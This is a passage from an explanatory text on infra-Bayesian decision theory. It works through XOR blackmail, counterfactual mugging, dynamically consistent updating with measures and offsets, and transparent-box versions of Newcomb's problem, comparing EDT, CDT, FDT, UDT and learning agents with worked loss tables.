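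Kosoy regarded the replacement of Nirvana as a detail and replied mainly that the objection relies on the wrong test. The usual comparison between decision theories gives each agent a ready-made model, in whatever form suits the theory. An EDT agent has a probability distribution, a CDT agent has a network of physical causes, and an FDT agent has a network that also includes logical dependence. None of the theories explains whether or how an agent could learn such a model.

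Kosoy instead asks what a learning agent converges to when it starts without knowing which problem it faces. The supra-POMDP for Newcomb's problem is then one hypothesis among many, and the same decision rule has to work whether or not it is true. The modeller still has to include a suitable hypothesis in the agent's prior, but does not tell the agent to rely on it or to assume that Omega is a perfect predictor.

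The critic accepted that decision theorists had neglected learning but disagreed with Kosoy's general approach. Infra-Bayesianism also has no advantage on the opaque box, in Kosoy's test, over the classical learners it is compared with. Kosoy acknowledged that these learners succeed on the original problem but claimed that they fail on others, including repeated versions of XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. Kosoy's reply therefore depends on how infra-Bayesian agents perform on those problems.

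An agent could converge to the right payoff by brute force, trying every policy many times and keeping the best one. This would work for Newcomb's problem, which has two policies, but an agent that makes a yes-or-no choice in each of twenty possible situations has more than a million policies to try. Kosoy calls this kind of blind trial and error "missing the point". A supra-POMDP describes how predictions, actions and observations are related, so an agent that learns this structure should need far less experience than one that tests every policy.

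## XOR blackmail

EDT agents and most ordinary learners do as well as an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, but they do worse on XOR blackmail. XOR is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have infested the house. There is a 1 per cent chance that the rumour is true, in which case the damage will cost $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but never lies finds out whether there are termites, and foresees how the homeowner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true, and the letter explains this:

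- There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter arrives, and the homeowner must decide whether to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein first told the story in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), using an AI system that trades shares. Yudkowsky and Soares used the version with termites. An entry on the forum LessWrong calls it the *termite dilemma*, and Yudkowsky objects there that it isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor did not cause the infestation and does not threaten to do anything if the homeowner refuses.

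### What paying changes

The homeowner's policy determines when the letter comes.

| Homeowner's policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, pays $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Termites are equally likely under both policies, but a payer gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and a refuser gets it 1 per cent of the time. The payer spends an extra $990 on average without reducing the risk of termites, and gets only letters that indicate the house has none.

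If the probability of termites is *p* and the demand is *d* dollars, a payer loses (1 − *p*)*d* dollars more on average than a refuser, so refusing is the better policy whenever the house might not have termites. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the AI system $150 million, and the demand is $100 million. A payer therefore loses $100.2 million on average, and a refuser loses $0.6 million.

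### Why an EDT agent pays

An EDT agent treats its own action as evidence. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean that there are no termites and the agent loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean that there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. The agent therefore pays, although the payment does not affect the termites. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein offer this problem as an example.

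A CDT agent refuses. Whatever probability it gives to termites after reading the letter, paying would leave that probability unchanged and cost another $1,000.

An FDT agent also refuses, but it does so by comparing the two policies in the table. The letter comes when the house is sound if the agent's decision function outputs "pay", and when the house is infested if it outputs "refuse", but the chance of termites is 1 per cent either way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation. Its formula includes the $1,000 payment even when there are termites, which would give a payer an expected cost of $11,000 here. The correct figure is $10,990, because a payer with termites never receives the letter.

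CDT and FDT agents also disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that has received the letter, refused, and found termites. A CDT agent thinks that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and the money would have been wasted. But then both statements in the letter would have been false, so the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks that if it were the kind of agent that pays, it would never have received the letter.

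Refusers do better on average than payers when the comparison includes everyone who might have received a letter. A defender of EDT could reply that, among people who do receive it, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. That comparison is misleading because the letter reaches payers only when their houses are sound and refusers only when their houses are infested.

Kosoy has pointed out that an EDT agent would also want to prevent itself from paying. Before any letter arrives, a commitment to refuse is not evidence of termites, so an EDT agent that could bind itself then would do so to reduce its expected cost from $10,990 to $10,000. If it cannot bind itself, it pays when the letter comes.

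According to Yudkowsky and Soares, two common repairs to EDT do not help in XOR blackmail. The first, the "tickle defence", relies on self-knowledge. In the lesion problem, an agent that already feels the desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so it has no reason to abstain. In XOR blackmail, even if an agent knew its own motives perfectly, paying after it received the letter would still imply that there were no termites. The second repair, ratification, requires that a choice still look best to an agent that expects to make it. Paying qualifies because an EDT agent that expects to pay still prefers to. The agent reliably refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero, since it then cannot evaluate what paying would imply.

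Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. A prisoner's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him, and a red light is evidence that they will. There are two rounds, and he forgets the first before the second begins. When he sees a red light, he can pay $1 to make sure that the light will be red in any later round. The only benefit of paying is that the red light becomes weaker evidence of torture, yet under EDT he should pay. This result, unlike the one in XOR blackmail, depends on a disputed view about how to assign probabilities when one doesn't know which round it is.

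### Why ordinary learners pay

The simple learner that one-boxes in the repeated opaque-box problem shows why Kosoy says that ordinary reinforcement learning fails here. It compares the average losses that follow each action, in this case each response to a letter. Measured in millions of dollars, paying when there are no termites has a loss of 0.001, and termites have a loss of 1. Suppose the learner explores by paying in one round out of ten and refuses in the rest. The predictor foresees what it would do in each round, including the exploratory ones. On average, 1,000 rounds turn out like this:

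| What the learner would do with a letter | Rounds | Letter comes | No letter, termites | No letter, no termites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 99, all without termites | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | 900 | 9, all with termites | 0 | 891 |

The learner receives 108 letters. It pays after 99 of them, with an average loss of 0.001, and refuses after the other 9, with an average loss of 1. It therefore pays more and more often. By the time it always pays, it receives a letter in 99 per cent of rounds, and its average loss per round has risen from about 0.0101 to 0.01099.

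More experience of this kind does not help, because every refusal really is followed by a loss of $1,000,000. The evidence against paying comes from the rounds without a letter. Termites appear in 1 per cent of rounds, whether the learner would have paid or refused. But the learner only scores what it does after a letter, so it ignores infestations that come without one.

In XOR blackmail, unlike in the opaque-box problem, no ordinary environment can represent the predictor, because the probability that the agent receives a letter depends on what the agent would do after reading it.

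A learner could instead score whole policies, as in the randomised version of Newcomb's problem. Refusing would then have a lower average loss, but only by 0.00099 a round, and the occasional loss of $1,000,000 makes the averages very noisy. Using only these averages, the learner would have to try each policy for about 80,000 rounds before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes learners that similarly tend to make the choices EDT recommends when the environment explicitly predicts them. The theory defines only the rewards an agent actually obtains, not those its other options would have yielded.

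Whether an ordinary learner pays also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose that, like the predictor Bell and colleagues studied, it knows only the learner's probabilities. It guesses "pay" as often as the learner pays, but independently of what the learner would do in that round. Some of its letters would then be false, and the chance of termites after a letter would be the same whether the learner paid or refused. An ordinary learner could discover that paying costs $1,000 and has no benefit, and would learn to refuse.

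A learner that keeps exploring and scores single actions therefore gets only one of the two problems right, whichever kind of predictor it faces. If the predictor foresees the action itself, the learner one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but pays in XOR blackmail. If the predictor knows only the probability of each action, the learner refuses to pay but takes both boxes.

### The infra-Bayesian calculation

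The supra-POMDP for XOR blackmail is built the same way as the one for the opaque box. The agent receives a letter with probability 0.99 if Murphy chooses the prediction "pay" and 0.01 if Murphy chooses "refuse". A wrong prediction leads to a contradiction only if a letter comes, because otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

| Agent's policy | Murphy's prediction | Letter comes | No letter comes | Remaining mass | Expected loss |
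|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.01 × 1 | 1 | 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | Mass of 0.01 vanishes | 0.99 × 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.01 × 1 | 0.99 × 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | Pay | Mass of 0.99 vanishes | 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the agent would pay, Murphy maximizes the loss by predicting this correctly, and the worst-case loss is 0.01099. If Murphy predicted "refuse" instead, the letter would come only when there were termites. The agent would then pay, contradicting the prediction, so the only history left would be the one with no letter and no termites, where the loss is zero.

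If the agent would refuse to pay, the worst-case loss is 0.01 whichever prediction Murphy makes. If Murphy predicts "pay", a letter arrives whenever the house is sound, and the agent's refusal removes all of those histories. The only remaining history has termites and no letter, with a mass of 0.01 and a loss of 1.

The agent therefore refuses. The two worst-case losses match the expected costs of $10,990 and $10,000, so the infra-Bayesian choice is also FDT-optimal.

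Murphy's two predictions are equally bad for a refuser only when there is a single round, because mass that vanishes in one round also removes its losses from every other round. Over two rounds, a refuser's average loss is 0.01 if Murphy predicts correctly both times, but 0.00505 if one prediction is wrong. With more rounds, a wrong prediction lowers the average further. The worst-case average therefore stays at 0.01 for an agent that always refuses, and at 0.01099 for one that always pays.

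### Losing only part of the mass

A wrong prediction always removes all the mass in the opaque-box problem, but in XOR blackmail it removes only the histories in which a letter comes, and the others keep their original mass. This matters most when the agent would refuse and Murphy predicts that it will pay. The remaining history has termites, but its mass is 0.01, so it adds only 0.01 to the expected loss.

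If the theory instead rescaled the remaining mass to 1, as Bayes' rule does after ruling something out, termites would be certain in the remaining history and a refuser's worst-case loss would be 1. A payer's would still be 0.01099, so the agent would pay. Leaving the mass unscaled keeps the probability of termites at 1 per cent and prevents Murphy from gaining by making a prediction that the agent is very likely to contradict. This protection is unnecessary in the opaque-box problem, because a wrong prediction there leaves no mass to rescale.

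However, the agent would also refuse if contradictions removed no mass, so that the history continued even after Murphy made a wrong prediction. A refuser's worst-case loss would still be 0.01 and a payer's 0.01099, because paying never reduces the chance of termites. This is essentially the CDT agent's reasoning. In the opaque-box problem, the same change would make the agent take both boxes. The advantage of vanishing mass is that a single rule leads the agent to one-box and to refuse the letter, whereas CDT and EDT agents each get only one of these problems right by FDT's standard.

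An agent that always pays has a regret of 0.00099 a round on this supra-POMDP, so an agent whose regret on it goes to zero can pay in only a vanishing proportion of rounds, as with two-boxing. A general theorem, explained in a later section, covers this case because the letter has a positive probability under both policies. Aryal and colleagues did not simulate XOR blackmail, so their results do not show whether their program would learn to refuse.

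## Counterfactual mugging and the rule for updating

By FDT's standard, CDT and EDT agents each get one of the two previous problems right, but both fail at counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor, the "mugger", tosses a fair coin and tells the agent how it landed. On heads, the mugger asks the agent for $100, and the agent can pay or refuse. On tails, the mugger gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules from the start.

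An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average (½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100), while an agent that would refuse gains nothing. But when the mugger asks for the money, the coin has already landed heads, so the agent can no longer win the $10,000.

### Which agents pay

A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot change how the coin landed. An EDT agent also refuses, because it takes into account everything it has observed, and given that the coin landed heads, an agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than one that doesn't. Paying is not good news about anything here, whereas in XOR blackmail it was good news about the termites.

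Both agents refuse to pay after the toss, but they would bind themselves to pay if they could do so before the toss and the mugger's prediction, because the commitment is worth $4,950 on average.

An FDT agent that chooses whole policies pays. The function that produces its response to heads also determines what the mugger predicts on tails, so the agent compares paying, which has an expected value of $4,950, with refusing, which has an expected value of zero. A UDT agent pays for the same reason.

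Paying is easier to justify when the problem repeats. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always pays spends about $50,000 and receives about $5,000,000. In a single round, paying can look wasteful because the agent knows that it will get nothing in return.

An ordinary learner still refuses, however often the problem repeats. Gelb scales the losses so that receiving $10,000 has a loss of 0 and paying $100 has a loss of 1. Ending the round with no gain or loss of money then has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. Suppose the learner explores by being ready to pay in one round out of ten, and the mugger foresees what it would do in each round. On average, 1,000 rounds turn out like this:

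| What the learner would do on heads | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 50 rounds, loss 1 | 50 rounds, loss 0 |
| Refuse | 450 rounds, loss 0.990 | 450 rounds, loss 0.990 |

The learner acts only on heads, where paying has a loss of 1 and refusing has a loss of 0.990. It therefore refuses more and more often, and its average loss rises from 0.941 to 0.990. All fifty rewards come in rounds where the mugger asked for nothing, so the learner never credits them to its willingness to pay.

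Here a learner of this kind fails against both types of predictor, whereas in the two earlier problems it failed against only one. Even if the mugger knew only the learner's probability of paying, the rewards on tails would still have no connection to any particular payment.

A learner that scored whole policies would quickly find that paying is better. Five rounds of each policy are enough for the expected difference in average loss to exceed twice its standard error, compared with about 80,000 rounds in XOR blackmail.

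### The worst case for each policy

The supra-POMDP has the same structure as before. Murphy chooses a prediction, and any action that contradicts it removes the mass of that history. An action can contradict the prediction only on heads, because the agent makes no decision on tails.

| Agent's policy | Murphy's prediction | Heads | Tails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
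| Pay | Refuse | Mass of 0.5 vanishes | 0.5 × 0.990 | 0.495 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.5 × 0.990 | 0.5 × 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Refuse | Pay | Mass of 0.5 vanishes | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |

The worst-case loss is 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays, which is the FDT-optimal choice. In both cases, Murphy maximizes the loss by predicting correctly.

Against an agent that pays, Murphy gains only 0.005 by predicting correctly in a single round. The advantage is larger when the problem repeats, because a wrong prediction also removes half of the mass from every later round.

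This result depends on how the theory treats contradictions. If contradictions removed no mass, Murphy would predict that a payer would refuse. The payer would then lose $100 on heads and receive nothing on tails, for an expected loss of 0.995, so the agent would prefer to refuse. If contradictions removed mass but the theory rescaled the remainder to 1, both policies would have a worst-case loss of 0.990, and the agent would be indifferent. In XOR blackmail, the agent made the right choice as long as the theory did not rescale, but here the contradictory mass must also vanish.

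### How updating can undo a plan

So far, the agent has compared complete policies before the coin toss. An agent that learns over time also needs a rule for updating its beliefs as observations come in. With a bad rule, it may plan to pay and then refuse when it sees heads.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after any observation, it ranks the possible ways of continuing in the same order as it would have ranked them at the start. A Bayesian in an ordinary environment has this property automatically. An agent with a set of distributions can lose it by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, even if nobody is predicting its choices.

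Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has two hypotheses about the losses, Copy and Reverse Heads, but assigns them no probabilities. The version below lowers one of the losses from 1 to 0.9, as a reader suggested.

| Coin | Agent says | Loss in Copy | Loss in Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 0 | 0.9 |
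| Heads | "Tails" | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 0 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. Its expected loss is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. Saying what the coin shows has an expected loss of 0 in Copy but 0.7 in Reverse Heads. The other two plans have worst cases of 0.7 and 1.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Under both hypotheses, this had a probability of one half, so applying Bayes' rule to each leaves both in the set. After the update, saying "heads" has a worst-case loss of 0.9 and saying "tails" has a worst-case loss of 1. The agent therefore says "heads", although it had planned to say "tails". An agent that does this every time the coin lands heads has a worst-case expected loss of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

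The agent goes wrong because it no longer counts what would have happened on tails. For the plan of saying "heads" on heads, the tails branch adds 0.25 to the expected loss in Reverse Heads but nothing in Copy. Before the toss, this 0.25 brought the plan's worst-case expected loss to 0.7, compared with 0.5 for saying "tails". Without the 0.25, saying "heads" looks better.

Updating each distribution separately also discards information about how well each one predicted the observation. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. After Bayes' rule rescales each distribution so that its total probability is 1, the two count equally in the set, even though the first made the observation fifty times as likely.

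### Measures with offsets

Diffractor and Vanessa solve both problems by recording more information. Each member of the set becomes a pair (*m*, *b*). The measure *m* is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, so its total mass need not be 1. The offset *b* is a number that represents loss from branches that observations have ruled out. If *f* is the loss function, the expected loss under the pair is

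*m*(*f*) + *b*,

where *m*(*f*) is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its mass. The worst-case loss is the largest such value in the set. An ordinary distribution is a pair with mass 1 and offset 0, and a contribution is a pair with mass at most 1 and offset 0.

Suppose the agent observes an event *L*. Let *g* be the loss function for the branches outside *L*, given what the agent would have done there. Aryal and colleagues, whose program applies this rule, write the first step of the update in a form equivalent to

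(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to *L*, *b* + *m*((1 − *L*)*g*)),

where *L* in the formula stands for 1 on histories in which the event happens and 0 on all others. The measure keeps only the histories that fit the observation, without rescaling them. The expected loss from all other histories moves into the offset.

In the coin game, both measures have a mass of 0.5 after heads. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, the offset is 0 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. The agent can now compare its options again:

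| Agent says | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.50 |

These are the same worst-case losses as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails". With the scale factors but not the offsets, the worst-case losses would have been 0.45 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", and the agent would have switched to "heads".

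The second step puts the losses back on a scale from 0 to 1. Let W(*f*) be the worst-case loss when the agent's losses are *f* within *L* and *g* outside it. The updated worst-case loss is

[W(*f*) − W(0)] / [W(1) − W(0)],

where W(0) and W(1) are the values when every outcome in *L* has a loss of 0 or 1. In the coin game, W(0) is 0.25 and W(1) is 0.75, so the updated losses are 0.9 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails". This step subtracts the same number from every option's loss and divides by the same positive number, so it never changes which option is best.

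The rule reduces to Bayes' rule when the set has a single member that is an ordinary distribution. Suppose that distribution gives *L* a probability P(*L*), and let *c* be the expected loss from the branches outside *L*. Then W(*f*) is P(*L*) × E[*f* | *L*] + *c*, W(0) is *c*, and W(1) is P(*L*) + *c*. The formula gives

P(*L*) × E[*f* | *L*] / P(*L*) = E[*f* | *L*],

which is the expected loss that Bayes' rule gives. The branches outside *L* add the same constant to every option, so a Bayesian can safely forget them. With several members, the constants may differ, and forgetting them can change which option has the lowest worst-case loss.

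A version of Bayes' rule also applies to a prior over several infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies its prior weight by its value of W(1) − W(0), and then rescales the weights to sum to one. For an ordinary distribution, this value is the probability of the observation. In general, it measures how much the worst case still depends on what happens after the observation. If nothing that happens within *L* can change a hypothesis's worst-case loss, the value is zero and the agent discards the hypothesis. The agent therefore doesn't give up when one of its hypotheses implies that its choices no longer matter.

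Updating a credal set can produce a set whose members have different masses and offsets, so no collection of ordinary distributions can represent it. The theory therefore needs the more general pairs even for an agent that starts with a credal set.

### The mugging after heads

The same update preserves the plan to pay the mugger. Before the toss, Murphy may choose either prediction, so the set has one member for each prediction. When the coin lands heads, both members keep a mass of 0.5, and the update adds the loss each would have produced on tails to its offset.

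| Prediction | Mass on heads | Offset from tails | Loss if the agent pays | Loss if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | Mass vanishes: 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | Mass vanishes: 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.495 = 0.990 |

The worst-case loss is 0.5 if the agent pays and 0.990 if it refuses. These match the values before the toss, and the agent pays the $100 even though it knows the coin landed heads.

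If the agent had applied Bayes' rule to each member, both masses would have risen to 1 and both offsets would have been zero. Paying would then have had a worst-case loss of 1 and refusing a worst-case loss of 0.990, so the agent would have refused, as an EDT agent does.

The payment causes nothing to happen on tails, and the agent need not believe otherwise. Refusing is consistent only with the prediction "refuse", and the offset for that prediction includes the missed reward. Contradicting a prediction removes the mass on heads but leaves the offset, because the offset represents a branch in which the agent never contradicted the prediction.

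### Why keep to the earlier plan?

The reader who suggested the change to the coin game questioned whether the earlier self should decide what to do. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" has the better worst case among the outcomes still possible. On this view, the example could equally show that the original plan was wrong.

Kosoy replied that one could raise the same doubt about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces a person's present beliefs to follow from their past ones. Both that rule and the infra-Bayesian one describe how an agent would update if its earlier self could make it act optimally by that self's standards. Kosoy considers this useful for learning algorithms because regret compares policies from the point of view of the prior. An algorithm that stopped using that point of view partway through could lose the guarantee its designers wanted.

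This argument is weaker when the later self reasons better than the earlier one. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that learns from the results of computations as well as from observations of the world. The earlier self may have good reason to trust the later self's judgement, and the agent's beliefs about the outside world could then change in ways that the usual rule does not allow.

Another reader suggested that full dynamic consistency might be too strict for agents with limited abilities, because such agents sometimes have to replace their whole model of a situation and may never return to circumstances where someone could exploit the inconsistency. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but expected that practical algorithms might use simpler updates. Kosoy suspected that in some kinds of environment, an agent could forget everything except the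 current state and lose little.

Under this rule, an agent's updated beliefs also depend on what it wants, unlike a Bayesian's. The offsets depend on the loss function and on what the agent would have done in branches that never happened. Two infra-Bayesian agents could therefore start with the same set, see the same evidence and end up with different sets because their goals differ. This makes it hard to interpret the pairs purely as claims about the world. One suggestion is to treat the mass as a measure of both how likely a possibility is and how much it matters to the agent's decision.

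Kosoy does not claim that the rule is new. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent one in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between acts rather than in terms of measures with offsets. Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms may matter more in practice than a good update rule.

### The relation to UDT

UDT avoids conflicts between earlier and later selves by never updating. An infra-Bayesian agent does update, but the offsets preserve the information it needs to make the same choices. Diffractor and Vanessa proved that, for any history the agent's policy can reach, if its behavior elsewhere is fixed, the agent prefers one continuation to another after updating exactly when it preferred it from the start.

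They also proved a direct link to UDT. If a hypothesis is a set of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy, the infra-Bayesian rule selects the policy with the best worst case over that set. They call this "maximin UDT". If the set has only one member, the rule selects the same policy as UDT.

The theorem requires that changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect on what happens now. For example, it allows a repeated Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box if it foresees one-boxing for the next 100 rounds. It excludes a version in which Omega fills the box only if it foresees one-boxing in every future round, because two-boxing once, a million rounds later, could then leave the box empty today.

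Real agents can only approximate this match with UDT. To calculate the offsets exactly, an agent would have to know what it would have done in every branch its observations have ruled out. The theorem also assumes that the hypothesis directly specifies which outcomes each policy can lead to. A supra-POMDP instead relies on the agent's actions to expose wrong predictions. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays has an even chance of exposing a wrong prediction, but when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a wrong prediction can prevent the agent from ever reaching the situation that would expose it.

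## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose box B is transparent too, so the agent sees whether it contains $1,000,000 before choosing. Box A still contains $1,000, and Omega still uses its prediction of the agent to decide whether to fill box B. A policy now specifies whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes when box B is full and when it is empty, so there are four policies.

Omega cannot follow the rule "fill box B if and only if the agent one-boxes" for every agent. An agent might plan to two-box if box B is full and one-box if it is empty, in which case Omega breaks the rule whether or not it fills the box. The rule has to specify whether Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box or an empty one, and the infra-Bayesian agent's success depends on which the rule specifies.

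A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because that always yields $1,000 more. EDT may give no answer if a perfect Omega fills the box only for agents that would one-box on seeing it full. Two-boxing in front of a full box then has probability zero, so an EDT agent cannot calculate the expected payoff of doing so. A small chance that Omega makes a mistake removes this difficulty, and the EDT agent then takes both boxes because it can see that the million is there either way.

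### A prediction about the empty box

In the empty-box version, Omega leaves box B empty if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty, and fills it otherwise. An agent that would take only box B on seeing it empty, and so get nothing, therefore always finds it full. The best policy is to one-box if box B is empty and two-box if it is full, which yields $1,001,000.

Gelb assigns a loss of 0 for receiving $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and 1 for $1,000. The supra-POMDP works as it did for the earlier problems.

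| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one-boxing in both cases (box full) | Murphy predicts one-boxing if empty, two-boxing if full (box full) | Murphy predicts two-boxing if empty (box empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box in both cases | $1,000,000: 0.001 | contradiction: 0 | contradiction: 0 | 0.001 |
| One-box if empty, two-box if full | contradiction: 0 | $1,001,000: 0 | contradiction: 0 | 0 |
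| Two-box if empty, one-box if full | $1,000,000: 0.001 | contradiction: 0 | $1,000: 1 | 1 |
| Two-box in both cases | contradiction: 0 | $1,001,000: 0 | $1,000: 1 | 1 |

The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy in the second row, which is also FDT-optimal. Murphy would like to predict that this agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, because that prediction would leave the box empty. But the agent would one-box, which contradicts the prediction and removes all the mass.

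Murphy could make the opposite mistake without being found out. If an agent would two-box on seeing an empty box but Murphy predicts that it would one-box, the box is full, so the agent never sees an empty box and the prediction is never tested. This mistake helps the agent, so Murphy has no reason to make it.

### A prediction about the full box

The full-box version is more common. Omega fills box B if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full, and leaves it empty otherwise. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes when it sees a full box and receives $1,000,000. Its policy for an empty box doesn't affect its payoff, because it never sees one.

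Gelb's losses for this version are 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one-boxing if full (box full) | Murphy predicts one-boxing if empty, two-boxing if full (box empty) | Murphy predicts two-boxing in both cases (box empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box in both cases | $1,000,000: 0 | nothing: 1 | contradiction: 0 | 1 |
| One-box if empty, two-box if full | contradiction: 0 | nothing: 1 | contradiction: 0 | 1 |
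| Two-box if empty, one-box if full | $1,000,000: 0 | contradiction: 0 | $1,000: 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Two-box in both cases | contradiction: 0 | contradiction: 0 | $1,000: 0.999 | 0.999 |

The worst-case rule requires the agent to two-box if the box is empty but allows either choice if the box is full, which is the only case where the choice matters by FDT's standard.

Consider an agent that would two-box if the box were empty and one-box if it were full. Murphy predicts that it would two-box in both cases, so the box is empty. As predicted, the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but no mass vanishes, because only a full box could expose the mistake and the mistake keeps the box empty.

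Repeating the problem does not help, because Murphy can make the same prediction in every episode. The worst-case average stays at 0.999 whether or not the agent would one-box on seeing a full box. The infinite reward of the original Nirvana trick does not help either, since the agent never does anything that would take it to Nirvana.

The real Omega predicts correctly, so an agent with a one-boxing policy would find a full box. But an infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to adopt that policy. It can have zero regret on this supra-POMDP while two-boxing forever and receiving $1,000 each time.

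Kosoy has noted that in some variants the agent strictly prefers a worse policy. Suppose it can accept $2,000 at the start of each episode instead of playing. If it plays, it is guaranteed only $1,000, because Murphy can leave the box empty. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore takes the $2,000 every time, while an FDT agent plays, one-boxes and receives $1,000,000.

An agent using the same worst-case rule would one-box in front of a full box if its law directly assigned to each policy the outcome that a perfect Omega would produce. Appel has pointed out that the theory can represent the problem in this form, but that translating it into a supra-POMDP changes the problem by allowing predictions that are wrong about situations the agent never reaches. Appel still sees an advantage in supra-POMDPs, because their more restricted form gives researchers a better chance of finding a practical learning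 algorithm.

### An Omega that sometimes fills the box anyway

In the noisy version, Omega always fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, and fills it with probability *e* if the agent would two-box. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to $1,001,000, about 0.001 to $1,000,000, about 0.999 to $1,000 and 1 to $0.

In this example, *e* is 0.1 and both policies two-box if box B is empty. If box B is full, the "one-boxer" takes only that box and the "two-boxer" takes both. If Omega foresees the policy correctly, the one-boxer always receives $1,000,000 and has a loss of 0.001. The two-boxer finds box B empty with probability 0.9, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.899. One-boxing is therefore FDT-optimal, as it is for any *e* below 0.999.

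In a single episode, the infra-Bayesian rule still ranks one-boxing and two-boxing equally. Murphy predicts that the one-boxer would two-box. With probability 0.9, the box is empty and the loss is 0.999. With probability 0.1, the box is full and the agent contradicts the prediction by one-boxing, so the probability mass on that outcome vanishes. The expected loss is 0.899, the same as the two-boxer's. They tie because a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, which is also the two-boxer's loss when it finds a full box and takes $1,001,000.

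Over two episodes, the tie breaks in favor of one-boxing. If Murphy wrongly predicts two-boxing in both, the one-boxer's history survives only if the box is empty both times, which has a probability of 0.81. The one-boxer's average loss is then 0.81 × 0.999, or about 0.809. If Murphy makes only one wrong prediction, the average loss is 0.9 × (0.999 + 0.001)/2 = 0.45. The one-boxer's worst-case loss is therefore 0.809, while the two-boxer's is still 0.899 because Murphy predicts it correctly and loses no mass.

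With more episodes, Murphy does best by mixing wrong and correct predictions. Suppose Murphy makes *k* wrong predictions about the one-boxer in *n* episodes. The remaining mass is 0.9^k, whatever the order of the predictions, because a contradiction removes the entire history. The average loss is

0.9^k × [0.999*k* + 0.001(*n* − *k*)] / *n*.

The table shows the result for 100 episodes.

| Wrong predictions | Remaining mass | Average loss before multiplying by the mass | Expected average loss |
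|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.201 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.999 | 0.00003 |

Murphy does best with nine wrong predictions, which gives the one-boxer a worst-case average loss of about 0.035. The two-boxer's is still 0.899. After about 9,000 episodes, even one wrong prediction leaves Murphy worse off, so the one-boxer's worst case is 0.001, the FDT-optimal loss.

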